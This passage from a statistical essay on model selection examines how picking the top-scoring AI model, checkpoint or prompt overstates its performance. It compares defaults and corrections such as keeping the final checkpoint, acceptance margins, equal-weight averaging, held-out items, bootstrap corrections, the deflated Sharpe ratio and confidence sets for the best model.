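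where b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats safe responses as correct answers and estimates each model's ability with a standard normal prior. The prior pulls every estimate toward the group average, so the method has the same weakness as empirical Bayes on a leaderboard. If an ability estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the shrinkage weight is about 0.98, so the leader's estimate barely moves.

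Unlike the empirical Bayes method, item response theory can change the order of the models. Once the items' parameters are known, the ability estimate depends on the sum of the discrimination parameters, a, of the items a model got right, so two models with the same number of correct answers can have different estimated abilities. If every item had the same discrimination, only the number of correct answers would matter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* rejects that assumption on all eight benchmarks it examines, with discrimination varying about tenfold within each one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also ranks models by estimated ability instead of plain accuracy, partly because difficult items can still separate strong models when most easy items no longer do.

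Weighting the items could reduce noise and lead to better choices, but only if the weights are accurate. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that benchmarks often have many items but only tens or hundreds of models to calibrate them on, far fewer test-takers than a large human exam. It also cites simulations in which the estimates are less reliable when abilities don't follow a normal distribution. A leaderboard with a long tail of weak entries and a tight cluster at the top is likely to have both problems.

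## Does falling back on a naive default lead to a better choice?

Shrinking equally noisy scores toward an average changes the forecast for the winner but not which candidate wins. A naive default replaces picking the top scorer with a choice that uses no performance estimates. Anyone working with AI models has at least three such defaults: keeping the last checkpoint of a training run, keeping the version already in use, or combining all the candidates equally, as the 1/N rule does with assets.

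### Keeping the final checkpoint

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model on example answers. Developers save checkpoints along the way, and the simplest choice is to keep the last one. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether choosing by score does any better. They used 60 runs that trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on math problems. Each run left between 11 and 31 checkpoints, or 10 in a few cases, and they compared three rules for choosing one:

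- The accuracy rule picks the checkpoint that answers the most selection items correctly.
- The agreement rule picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints, so it doesn't need to know which answers are right.
- The loss rule picks the checkpoint that gives the highest probability to the reference answers.

They then scored the chosen checkpoint and the final checkpoint on the same held-out items. Later they repeated the test on 12 new runs that trained models on commonsense questions, following a plan they had fixed before training began. The table shows each rule's average gain over the final checkpoint, in percentage points.

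| Rule | Math, 32 items | Math, about 310 items | Commonsense, 32 items | Commonsense, 1,024 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.31 | +0.01 | −0.78 | +0.09 |
| Agreement | −0.14 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| Loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | −1.38 | −0.96 |

With about 310 math items, choosing by accuracy gained 0.01 points over doing nothing, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. The interval for commonsense runs from −0.06 to +0.22. Chang and colleagues rightly call these gains unresolved, because both intervals include zero and that doesn't prove the two rules are equally good. But the intervals make a large average gain unlikely.

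Results varied around the average. The 60 math runs came from 19 combinations of model, task and training settings, and the accuracy rule beat the final checkpoint in nine combinations and lost to it in ten. In a third test, on 12 of the existing runs, the rule's gain rose with the number of selection items, from −0.06 points with 32 to +0.35 with 1,024, although the interval for the larger set still ran from −0.36 to +1.34. With a large enough selection set, the rule might beat the default.

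With the full selection set, the accuracy rule beat the loss rule by 0.71 points on math and 1.05 on commonsense. Comparing only those two rules would suggest that choosing by accuracy is a clear improvement, but neither rule reliably beat the final checkpoint. The comparison therefore needs to include that default, and DeMiguel and colleagues proposed 1/N as a benchmark for the same reason.

### How much of a checkpoint's lead is luck?

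In a larger set of 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints from the same run were typically 3.5 points apart on the test, and the highest scorer beat the final checkpoint by an average of 0.97 points. To find out how much of such a lead is real, Chang and colleagues split each test in half at random, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and scored it on both halves.

The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to select it and by 0.05 points on the other half. Averaged over many splits, the final checkpoint scores the same on both halves, so the gap of 1.29 points (from unrounded figures) is the amount by which the winner's score was overstated, and almost all of its apparent advantage was luck. The agreement rule had a gap of only 0.31 points, probably because it can't favor a checkpoint for being right on particular items.

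A developer who keeps the final checkpoint avoids this overstatement, because the choice uses no scores and an ordinary test score is therefore unbiased. The developer can also use every available item to measure the model rather than to choose it. In these experiments, keeping the final checkpoint produced a more accurate score without a detectable loss in quality.

One likely reason is that the final checkpoint has had the most training. These runs also gradually reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model, and this tends to help a model stabilize. The final checkpoint could therefore be expected to do better than the others even before the test. In Bayesian terms, it has a higher prior mean, whereas the accuracy rule treats every checkpoint as equally promising beforehand.

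The default would do worse if training went wrong near the end. Chang and colleagues studied fairly short fine-tuning runs on small datasets, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning, where a model can lose abilities late in training.

### Requiring a margin

Another default is to keep the current version unless a rival beats it by some margin. Suppose a company knows its current version's true score from long use, and tests each rival on roughly 500 items, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. If a rival is equally good, any lead it shows is luck.

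1. The rival's measured lead is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points.
2. The company adopts the rival if the lead is larger than the margin m. The true lead is zero, so the whole measured lead is overstatement.
3. Averaged over all decisions, counting zero when the company keeps its current version, the overstatement is 2φ(m/2). This is 0.80 points with no margin and 0.48 with a margin of 2 points.
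4. The company adopts the rival in a share 1 − Φ(m/2) of cases, which is 50% with no margin and 16% with a margin of 2 points. Dividing by this share gives the average overstatement for adopted rivals, which is 1.6 points with no margin and about 3.05 with a margin of 2.

The margin therefore reduces the overstatement across all decisions but nearly doubles it for the rivals that succeed. The reduction matters to someone adding up the forecasts from a year of decisions, but someone reading the announcement of a new version faces the larger overstatement, because the company doesn't announce the rivals it rejected.

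A margin can't improve the choice when all the rivals are as good as the current version, since the selection loss is then zero anyway. When they differ, the best margin depends on how good rivals usually are. Suppose their true leads are normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², and the noise variance is σ². A company that wants the highest expected true value should switch whenever the shrunken lead is positive, which means whenever

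measured lead > −μσ²/s².

If rivals are as good as the current version on average, μ is zero and the best margin is zero. If they are usually worse, μ is negative and the company should require a positive margin. That margin should be larger when the test is noisy or the rivals differ little from one another. The table shows the results when s and σ are both 2 points, with all figures in points and averaged over all decisions.

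| Margin | Overstatement, rivals equal on average | Selection loss, rivals equal on average | Overstatement, rivals 2 points worse on average | Selection loss, rivals 2 points worse on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Never switch | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

A larger margin always reduces the overstatement, but it improves the choice only when rivals are usually worse than the current version. In that case, never switching beats switching to every rival with a higher score.

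This assumes that switching is free. If switching costs as much as one point of performance is worth, the shrunken lead must exceed one point to justify it. In the example where rivals are equal on average, the shrinkage weight is 0.5, so the company should require a measured lead of more than two points.

### Acceptance rules in self-rewriting loops

In the self-rewriting loops described earlier, most rewrites after the first generation made the instruction worse, which is when a margin should help. Hu and Tang tested this by comparing greedy acceptance, which takes any version with a higher score, with three stricter rules:

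- The Bayes gate shrinks each measured gain using a prior from earlier pilot runs. It accepts the best version only if both its measured gain and its shrunken gain are positive.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best version on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
- The McNemar test looks only at the items on which two versions get different results, and accepts the new one if its advantage is significant at the 5% level. A version that loses none of these items must win at least five of them, and one that loses a single item must win at least seven.

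They ran each rule eight times on each of four combinations of model and task. The table shows the results averaged over the four combinations. Gains and overstatements are in percentage points, and a harmful version is one that lowered accuracy on the held-out items.

| Rule | True gain, 16 items | Overstatement of final score, 16 items | Versions accepted, 16 items | Harmful versions, 16 items | True gain, 64 items |
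|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 7.2 | 16.7 | 69 | 19 | 9.3 |
| Bayes gate | 5.0 | 15.9 | 50 | 15 | 8.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | 5.6 | 13.1 | 31 | 5 | 8.6 |
| McNemar test | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3 | 0 | 7.7 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance on average. With 16 items, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points lower (95% interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher). Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, which could be chance. The McNemar test accepted no harmful versions and removed most of the overstatement, but only because it accepted almost nothing. On TREC, where good rewrites were available, it missed 7 to 12 points of true gain.

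Some individual results went the other way. With 64 items, the Bayes gate gained 20.2 points for the smaller model on TREC, compared with 18.5 for greedy acceptance. The gate did worst on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run. Errors in estimating the prior can hurt this rule's performance, much as errors in estimating the best mixture can hurt that of Tu and Zhou's portfolios.

### Why better single decisions did not improve whole runs

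The stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang tested them on one decision at a time, with fresh items each time. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance in the settings where they could compare the two. With 128 items, the gate's advantage shrank to 0.08 points.

The gate helped mainly because it accepted fewer changes, not because it selected better ones. It accepted a new version in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. Under both rules, nearly 60% of the accepted versions were harmful.

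A whole loop reuses the same items, so a new version may have to beat an earlier lucky score. This may already give greedy acceptance a hidden margin, and adding another could block real improvements. Hu and Tang also tried a loop that drew 64 new items for each generation, which removes the hidden margin. Over three runs, it accepted 33 versions instead of 16, and its average true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This fits the explanation, but three runs are too few to establish it.

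The single-decision test also shares a limitation with Hu and Tang's shrinkage test, because its candidates came from loops with 256 selection items. Hu and Tang don't recommend any of the stricter rules as a general remedy.

### What would 1/N mean for AI models?

A company could copy the 1/N rule exactly by sending an equal share of its requests to each of N models. Its average score would then be the average of their true scores, which can't exceed the best model's. An investor accepts an average return because spreading the money makes that return less risky. A company that handles thousands of separate requests already averages out most of the luck in individual answers, so splitting the requests among models mainly protects it against having chosen a bad one.

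Combining the models is more promising than alternating between them. The average of two people's estimates of the same quantity is often better than either estimate, because their errors partly cancel. Forecasters have studied such combinations for more than fifty years and, like DeMiguel and colleagues, have been surprised by how well simple methods do. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the puzzle's name to Stock and Watson, who in 2004 described the repeated finding that simple combinations of forecasts beat sophisticated ones. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, also reports that equal weights often outperform more complicated schemes.

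The main explanation is again estimation error. Suppose a forecaster combines two unbiased forecasts, giving weight w to the first and 1 − w to the second.

1. The error of the combination is the same weighted sum of the two forecasts' errors.
2. The variance of this error is lowest at some best share w*. Any other share adds (w − w*)² × D, where D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts' errors.
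3. Equal weights therefore add (½ − w*)² × D.
4. If the forecaster estimates the best share from past errors and is off by a random amount u, this adds E(u²) × D on average.

When two forecasts are combined, equal weights do better than estimated weights if the best weight differs from one half by less than the typical error in estimating it. Suppose the forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.2. The best weight on the first is about 0.55, which gives an error variance of 2.19, and using equal weights instead adds 0.02. With 25 past forecasts, the estimated weight is typically off by about 0.10, which adds 0.09. Estimating the weight gives a lower error variance than equal weights only after about 110 past forecasts.

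*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarizes Smith and Wallis's 2009 explanation of why a simple average of forecasts can beat one with estimated weights. If the best weights are close to equal, the estimated weights can be further from them than equal weights are. Changes over time may also make past errors a poor guide to new ones.

The differences are also often small. In the example, both penalties are tiny compared with the variance of 2.19. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that variability in the underlying forecasts can easily hide large differences caused by the weights, so tests often fail to show that better weights helped.

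Equal weights are a bad choice when one forecast is much worse than the other. If the errors are independent and the second forecast has more than three times the error variance of the first, the simple average is less accurate than the first forecast alone. Similarity in quality matters just as much when the candidates are AI models.

### Averaging the parameters of several models

The closest thing to 1/N in AI development may be averaging the models themselves. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers can average each parameter across several networks with the same structure. This produces one model that takes no more computation to run than any of the originals.

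Averaging models' parameters doesn't average their behavior. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. One version has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = −1, so both leave the input unchanged. Averaging their parameters gives a = b = 0, and the new network outputs zero for every input. A portfolio can't fail this way, because its return is always the weighted sum of its assets' returns.

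Averaging works much better when the models have a common origin. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) reports that accuracy usually drops only slightly when the models share part of their training, but says it is still unclear why averaging combines them so well.

The practice became popular under the name "model soups" in 2022, when Wortsman and colleagues averaged versions of one model fine-tuned with different settings. *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) describes the three recipes that Wortsman's team proposed. The uniform soup gives every model an equal share. The greedy soup adds models one at a time, starting with the best scorer, and keeps those that improve the soup's score. The learned soup uses further training to set the shares. The greedy recipe gave the best results, so even the original work relied on scores to decide which models to include.

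### Does an equal average beat the best single model?

Maiti and colleagues compared equally weighted averages of models with the individual models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software functions correctly. They used four models with 70 billion parameters and five with 8 billion. All figures are percentages, and the first row is the average of the individual models' scores.

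| | 70-billion-parameter models | 8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual model | 67.2 | 66.2 |
| Best individual model | 78.6 | 72.4 |
| Equal average of all models | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Equal average of selected models | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| Selected models with tuned shares | 80.7 | 76.5 |

The equally weighted average of all the models scored slightly higher than the typical model but well below the best one. The weakest model in each group scored only about 54.5%. Removing some of the models before averaging raised the score by 10 points in the first group and 4 in the second.

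Unlike 1/N, the better recipes depend on benchmark scores. Maiti and colleagues choose models that do best on different categories of a benchmark, then search for the shares in the average that give the highest score. The best individual model is also picked by its score, but the tuned average is picked from many more candidates. Unless they measured the average's 2-to-4-point lead on items not used in the search, some of it is probably luck.

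Their results also show how parameter averaging differs from diversification. A weighted average of three returns always lies between the lowest and the highest, but a merged model can score well above or below all the models it combines. On MMLU-Pro, three of the 8-billion-parameter models scored between 33.1% and 34.2%, and their tuned average scored 38.9%. Two other ways of merging the same models, which discard some of the changes from fine-tuning, scored about 8%.

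### Averaging checkpoints from one run

Checkpoints from a single training run are better suited to averaging than models from different developers, because they are closely related and usually similar in quality. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) proposes two ways to handle scores that fluctuate during training. One averages the parameters of the last 2 to 20 checkpoints. The other combines the checkpoints' outputs instead, which avoids any damage from averaging parameters but requires running every checkpoint for each request.

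*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 merged models with the checkpoint already selected for Soofi S, a German–English model with about 30 billion parameters. The merged models were made by averaging different groups of checkpoints in equal or unequal shares. An equal average of 13 checkpoints had the best average rank across four measures of performance.

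| | German accuracy | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selected checkpoint | 80.10 | 77.39 |
| Equal average of 13 checkpoints | 80.34 | 77.28 |

The average was 0.24 points better in German and 0.11 points worse in English. The team saw no clear improvement and kept the selected checkpoint.

Droste and colleagues used the same benchmarks to select the checkpoint and to compare it with the averages, so its score may be slightly too high. The equal average's score may also be too high, because they identified it as the best of 22 merged models on those benchmarks. A fairer test would fix one averaging rule in advance and use new items. This result is evidence that an equal average of similar checkpoints can match a carefully selected checkpoint, but not that it is better.

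### Combining several models' answers

Models can also work together without changing their parameters. In Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer the same question, and another model, the aggregator, combines their answers into one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether using different models is better than asking the best model several times.

They first tested six models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. The best model won 53.1% of comparisons, and the six models averaged about 37%. Combining one answer from each raised the win rate to 59.1%, even though most of the other models were much weaker than the best. But combining six answers from the best model raised it to 65.7%. Most of the benefit over a single answer therefore came from having several answers to combine, and the weaker models made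 the result worse.

Li and colleagues then used three models, one good at general knowledge (MMLU), one at reasoning about code (CRUX) and one at math (MATH). The table gives accuracy in percent. The general model acted as the aggregator for both combinations.

| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the task | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Two answers from each of the three models | 67.9 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
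| Six answers from the best model for the task | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

The equal mixture beat the best single model on MMLU but lost to it by more than 5 points on the other two tests. Six answers from the best model did better than the equal mixture on all three tests. Even on a combined test that let each model use its own strength, only two mixtures beat repeated answers from one model, and by less than half a point.

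Asking the best model repeatedly isn't a naive default, because identifying the best model requires scores. The optimizer's curse matters little here because the differences are so large. On CRUX, the best model led the next one by more than 13 points. These models date from 2024, but the trade-off between the quality and variety of answers should also apply to newer ones. In more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that combining answers usually worked best when they were high-quality and fairly similar.

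### When do weaker models make a vote worse?

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and their errors are independent. The best model is right with probability p, and the other two are each right with probability q.

1. If the best model is right, the majority is right unless both of the others are wrong. This case contributes p(1 − (1 − q)²).
2. If the best model is wrong, the majority is right only if both of the others are right. This contributes (1 − p)q².
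3. The sum exceeds p when (1 − p)q² is larger than p(1 − q)², which means that p/(1 − p) must be less than the square of q/(1 − q).

If the best model is right 80% of the time, the other two must each be right more than two thirds of the time for the vote to help. At 70% each, the majority is right 82.6% of the time. At 60%, it is right only 74.4% of the time, so the company would do better using the best model alone.

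Real models often fail on the same questions, which reduces the benefit of voting just as correlated returns reduce the benefit of diversification. But a vote can improve average accuracy, whereas spreading money across assets can't raise the average return above the best asset's. A company with three models has to run all of them to take a vote, but the vote is most likely to help when their scores are nearly equal, which is also when the company may not know which is best.

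## Which other corrections work, and what do they cost?

A company that chooses the top-scoring model can still find out how good it really is, most simply by scoring it again on held-out items.

### Fresh items

Luck on the held-out items can't have helped the winner get chosen, so its score on them is right on average. The company doesn't need a prior, a count of the candidates or any knowledge of how their errors are correlated. But this works only until someone uses the items to make a choice. If the company tests three finalists on them and keeps the best, the winner's score will again be too high on average.

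The main drawback is that a small held-out set gives a noisy score. Hu and Tang measured this noise in their self-rewriting loops. They scored the first instruction and a late one on a few unused items, then compared the gain with that on 300 other held-out items. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Source of the estimated gain | Loops with 16 selection items | Loops with 64 | Loops with 256 |
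|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 16 fresh items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 fresh items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In the loops with 16 selection items, using 64 fresh items removed the average error of 10.8 points. This took 128 extra answers, a tenth as many as the loop had already used to score its candidates. But a single estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points, almost as much as the average true gain of 6.2. Some of that error comes from the 300 comparison items. Allowing for this, reducing the typical error to two points would take about 430 fresh items.

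In the loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own report had a smaller typical error than an estimate from 128 fresh items, because its average error was only 1.8 points and it was much less noisy.

Fresh items also have to differ from the old ones in content. Hu and Tang split their TREC items by ID number and later found 12 questions with the exact same text on both sides of the split. Removing them didn't change the main conclusions.

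If the supply of items is fixed, holding some back makes the choice itself less reliable. Suppose a company can give each of three models 2,000 items, and the models truly solve about 68.4%, 70% and 71.6% of such tasks. If their errors are independent, Smith and Winkler's corrected figures imply the following:

- Choosing on all 2,000 items gives an overstatement of about 0.3 points and a selection loss of about 0.2.
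- Choosing on 500 items and checking the winner on the other 1,500 removes the overstatement but raises the selection loss to about 0.7 points.

The company gives up almost half a point of real performance to correct an error of a third of a point. Splitting is more worthwhile when the candidates are nearly equal, because a wrong choice then sacrifices little performance.

### Repeated splits and the SIREN protocol

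The result of a single split depends on which items land in which half. Averaging over many random splits reduces this dependence, but different models may win on different splits. The average then describes how well the selection procedure works, which isn't quite the same as the true value of the model finally chosen.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a repeated-split protocol called SIREN for prompts and programs found by automatic tuning. It works as follows:

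1. The developer finishes tuning and fixes a shortlist of candidates.
2. The developer randomly divides a separate pool of items into two halves.
3. Each candidate's score on one half determines its weight, with higher scorers getting more.
4. The candidates' scores on the other half are averaged using these weights.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results. A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval without rerunning the tuning.

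The weights are proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is a prompt's score as a fraction and a smaller τ gives high scorers more weight. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. In a shortlist of two prompts with 40% and 30% accuracy, the weights would be 52.5% and 47.5%. SIREN therefore estimates roughly the shortlist's average score, which is what a developer could expect from picking one of its prompts at random.

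Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven models, two tuning methods, four tuning budgets and the math and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The winner's ordinary score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the expected score of the weighted rule, depending on the subject and tuning method, while SIREN was within 0.2 points of it. Most of the ordinary score's apparent overstatement came from comparing two different selection rules, since a winner should score above the average of its shortlist. When they compared each estimate with fresh-data performance under its own selection rule, the average absolute errors were 0.22 points for the ordinary score and 0.24 for SIREN.

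A developer who intends to use only the top prompt would need a much smaller τ, which puts nearly all the weight on the winner. That makes the confidence interval less reliable when candidates are nearly tied. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner in each split, and at least 93.7% of the time when it used smooth weights.

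### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement without setting any items aside. Their method needs a table showing how every entry did on every task, but no new model runs. For a benchmark with N tasks:

1. Draw m tasks at random, allowing repeats, where m is smaller than N. By default m is N to the power 0.9, which is 268 for a 500-task benchmark. Every entry keeps its own results on the drawn tasks, so any luck the entries share stays in the data.
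2. Rank the entries again on the drawn tasks.
3. Subtract the new winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. This is the excess due to luck in the draw.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the excess.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.

For SWE-bench Verified, the average excess was about 1.53 points. Multiplying by √(268/500), or 0.73, gives the 1.12-point estimate for first place.

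Drawing fewer than N tasks helps because the observed gaps between entries are partly luck. If two equally good models happen to score 79% and 78%, an ordinary bootstrap treats the one-point gap as real, so the winner changes too rarely between draws and the bootstrap underestimates the effect of luck. Smaller draws are noisier, so the accidental gap matters less. In the simulation described earlier, drawing fewer tasks raised the share of the overstatement removed from 68% to 85%.

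Xu and colleagues also tried the method in their split-half test of 14 real benchmarks, described earlier. It reduced the average size of the error from 2.38 points to 0.73 for first place, and by about half for second to fifth place. The table shows some of the first-place results, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Overstatement on half the tasks | Amount subtracted | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
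| SWE-bench Verified | 1.96 | 1.79 | +0.18 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 7.83 | 4.61 | +3.22 |
| Tau2 Retail | 4.58 | 3.05 | +1.53 |
| Tau2 Airline | 4.35 | 5.94 | −1.59 |
| LiveBench, all tasks | 0.24 | 0.85 | −0.61 |

The bootstrap subtracted too much on five of the 14 benchmarks, although some of these errors were tiny. It tends to overcorrect when the leader is clearly better. In a simulation with two models that truly solve 60% and 50% of 500 tasks, the better one almost always wins and its score is less than 0.01 points too high, but the bootstrap still subtracts 0.18 points on average. With draws of only 41 tasks, it subtracts 0.82 points.

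No general rule exists for choosing m. A smaller m helps when many models are tied but hides real differences when they aren't. On all 14 benchmarks, the default gave the smallest correction of the six settings tried. For Tau2 Airline, the estimates ranged from 3.07 to 6.13 points.

The proof assumes a fixed set of models, bounded scores, tasks drawn independently from one source, and groups of exactly tied models with clear gaps between groups. Models' scores on the same task can be correlated in any way. Related tasks are more of a problem because they violate the independence assumption. Treating tasks from the same code repository as related barely changed the estimate for SWE-bench Verified, but treating tasks with the same type of issue as related raised the estimate for Tau2 Telecom from 0.18 to 1.05 points. The 1.05 figure rests on only three types of issue, so it is mainly a warning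 that related tasks can matter.

### Finance's discount for the number of tries

The bootstrap needs results for every candidate, but an investor who sees a promising trading strategy may know only how many others its inventor tried. Someone who backtests a hundred worthless strategies, calculating what each would have earned on past prices, will probably find one with an excellent record.

In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio to allow for this. It first estimates the highest Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce among n independent strategies with no real skill:

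threshold = s × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/n) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(ne))].

Here, s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The expression in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of n normal draws. For n = 100 it gives 2.53, close to the exact value of 2.51.

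The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how confidently the strategy beats this threshold:

Φ[(SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR²/4)],

where SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio and T is the number of returns. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis how often they are extreme. Normal returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

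Suppose a strategy has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.30 over ten years, its returns are normally distributed, and s is 0.091, which is about what luck alone would produce.

| Strategies tried | Luck threshold | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 77% |

The same track record is convincing if it comes from the only strategy tried and weak if it is the best of a hundred. The correction gives a confidence level, not a forecast of the strategy's future return, and its accuracy depends on the reported number of tries, n. If many of the strategies are variations on one idea, n should be their effective number rather than the raw count.

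Live results suggest that backtests need a large discount. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtested and live performance of 215 strategies sold by investment banks, and found a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio. A 2016 study of 888 algorithms on the trading platform Quantopian found that a backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. Those results tended to fall further short of the backtest when the algorithm's developer had run more backtests.

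Selection is one possible cause, but a strategy can also stop working when other investors copy it. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published predictors of stock returns. Returns were 26% lower after the end of the data used in the original study, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of searching through the data, and attribute the further fall to investors who learned of the predictor. These studies support discounting backtests, but they don't test whether the deflated Sharpe ratio discounts them by the right amount.

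### Counting prompts

The same idea applies to prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* compares six ways to report the best prompt's score:

- report the score unchanged;
- hold out part of the items;
- swap the roles of selection and held-out items and average the results, known as cross-fitting;
- estimate the overstatement with a bootstrap;
- subtract a bound based on the number of prompts;
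- subtract a bound based on the effective number of prompts.

Correcting with the raw number overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction. The effective number gave a correction that matched or beat every other method on mean squared error.

Using the raw number of prompts as n in the approximation √(2 ln n) can overcorrect. With 100 prompts and 100 items, the correction could subtract up to 15 points, while the actual overstatement on Subj was 8.8 points.

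With 3.5 effective prompts, it would subtract at most 7.9 points, which is much closer. This may be partly because two errors described earlier cancel. The effective number is probably too low for that task, and the approximation is too high for so few prompts. Combining the preprint's effective number with the exact expected maximum would correct too little.

Estimating the effective number also requires item-level results for every prompt in the pool, and a developer who has those could use a bootstrap instead. The effective number is more useful if the developer can estimate it once and reuse it in similar searches.

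### When nobody knows how many versions were tried

Developers rarely publish how many model variants they tested privately, though *The Leaderboard Illusion* traced 27 to Meta. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its lead over a rival stopped being statistically significant.

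For 27 variants, Yang and Chen find that the required lead is the same as for 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. That is a lead of roughly 2.3 to 2.8 times its standard error, compared with 1.64 for a single try. Passing the test means that at least one of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival, though not necessarily the one it published.

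The right correlation is hard to find even with full data. In one family of fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the items from two benchmarks, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which is the kind of score the leaderboard ranks by. The smaller benchmark had 9% of the items but caused 91% of the noise in that average, and the models' errors on it were much less alike.

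Hidden variants were a secondary problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the 394 gaps between adjacent models, 391 weren't statistically significant even assuming the developer had tried only one version. Neighbors in a list of 395 models are bound to be close, so the leaderboard may still be able to separate good models from bad ones.

### Which models could be the best?

Some methods report a set of models that could plausibly be the best, instead of correcting the winner's score. A 95% confidence set should contain the truly best model in at least 95% of repeated tests.

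The usual approach is to compare models on the same items and drop any that are significantly worse than another. The threshold for significance has to be higher than for a single comparison, because with many models some large gaps will arise by luck. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes one standard way to set it, the Romano–Wolf method. This method divides the difference between each pair of models by its standard error, then uses a bootstrap to estimate how large the biggest of these values tends to be by luck.

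On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the difference between two entries is about 1.8 points, so a model would have to trail another model chosen in advance by about 3 points to be significantly worse. Correcting for 172 possible comparisons with the leader by dividing the 5% error rate by 172 raises the threshold to about 6 points. A bootstrap threshold would be lower because the comparisons are correlated.

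*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies this kind of method to data modeled on six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was truly the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task, and the 95% confidence sets contained 8 to 35 models. The selection loss can still be small when the chance of finding the best model is low. If twenty models are within half a point of each other, the winner will usually not be the best, but it will be at most half a point worse than the best.

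Xu and colleagues use their bootstrap to give each entry a range of plausible ranks. For the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the 80% range runs from first to sixth, and 13 of the 173 entries belong to the top group. This group grows to 29 with 99% ranges and shrinks to four if tasks from the same repository are treated as related.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) makes the sets smaller with a "zoom correction," which adapts to how close the other candidates are to winning. In all but one problem, the zoom correction gave smaller sets than a standard correction for all candidates. On Chatbot Arena data, it narrowed the set to a single model.

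A confidence set shows which models the test can't separate, so a buyer can choose among them on price or speed. It doesn't make the winner's score more accurate or identify a better model. A small test can also leave much weaker models in the set, and a buyer who takes the cheapest of 35 may give up real performance.

### Inference on winners

In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey estimate the winner's true value in a way that accounts for its having won. They look for the true value that would make the measured score unsurprising for a candidate that had to beat the others.

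With independent normal errors, let x be the winner's score, L the runner-up's score and σ the standard error. The estimate is the μ that satisfies

[1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((L − μ)/σ)] = ½.

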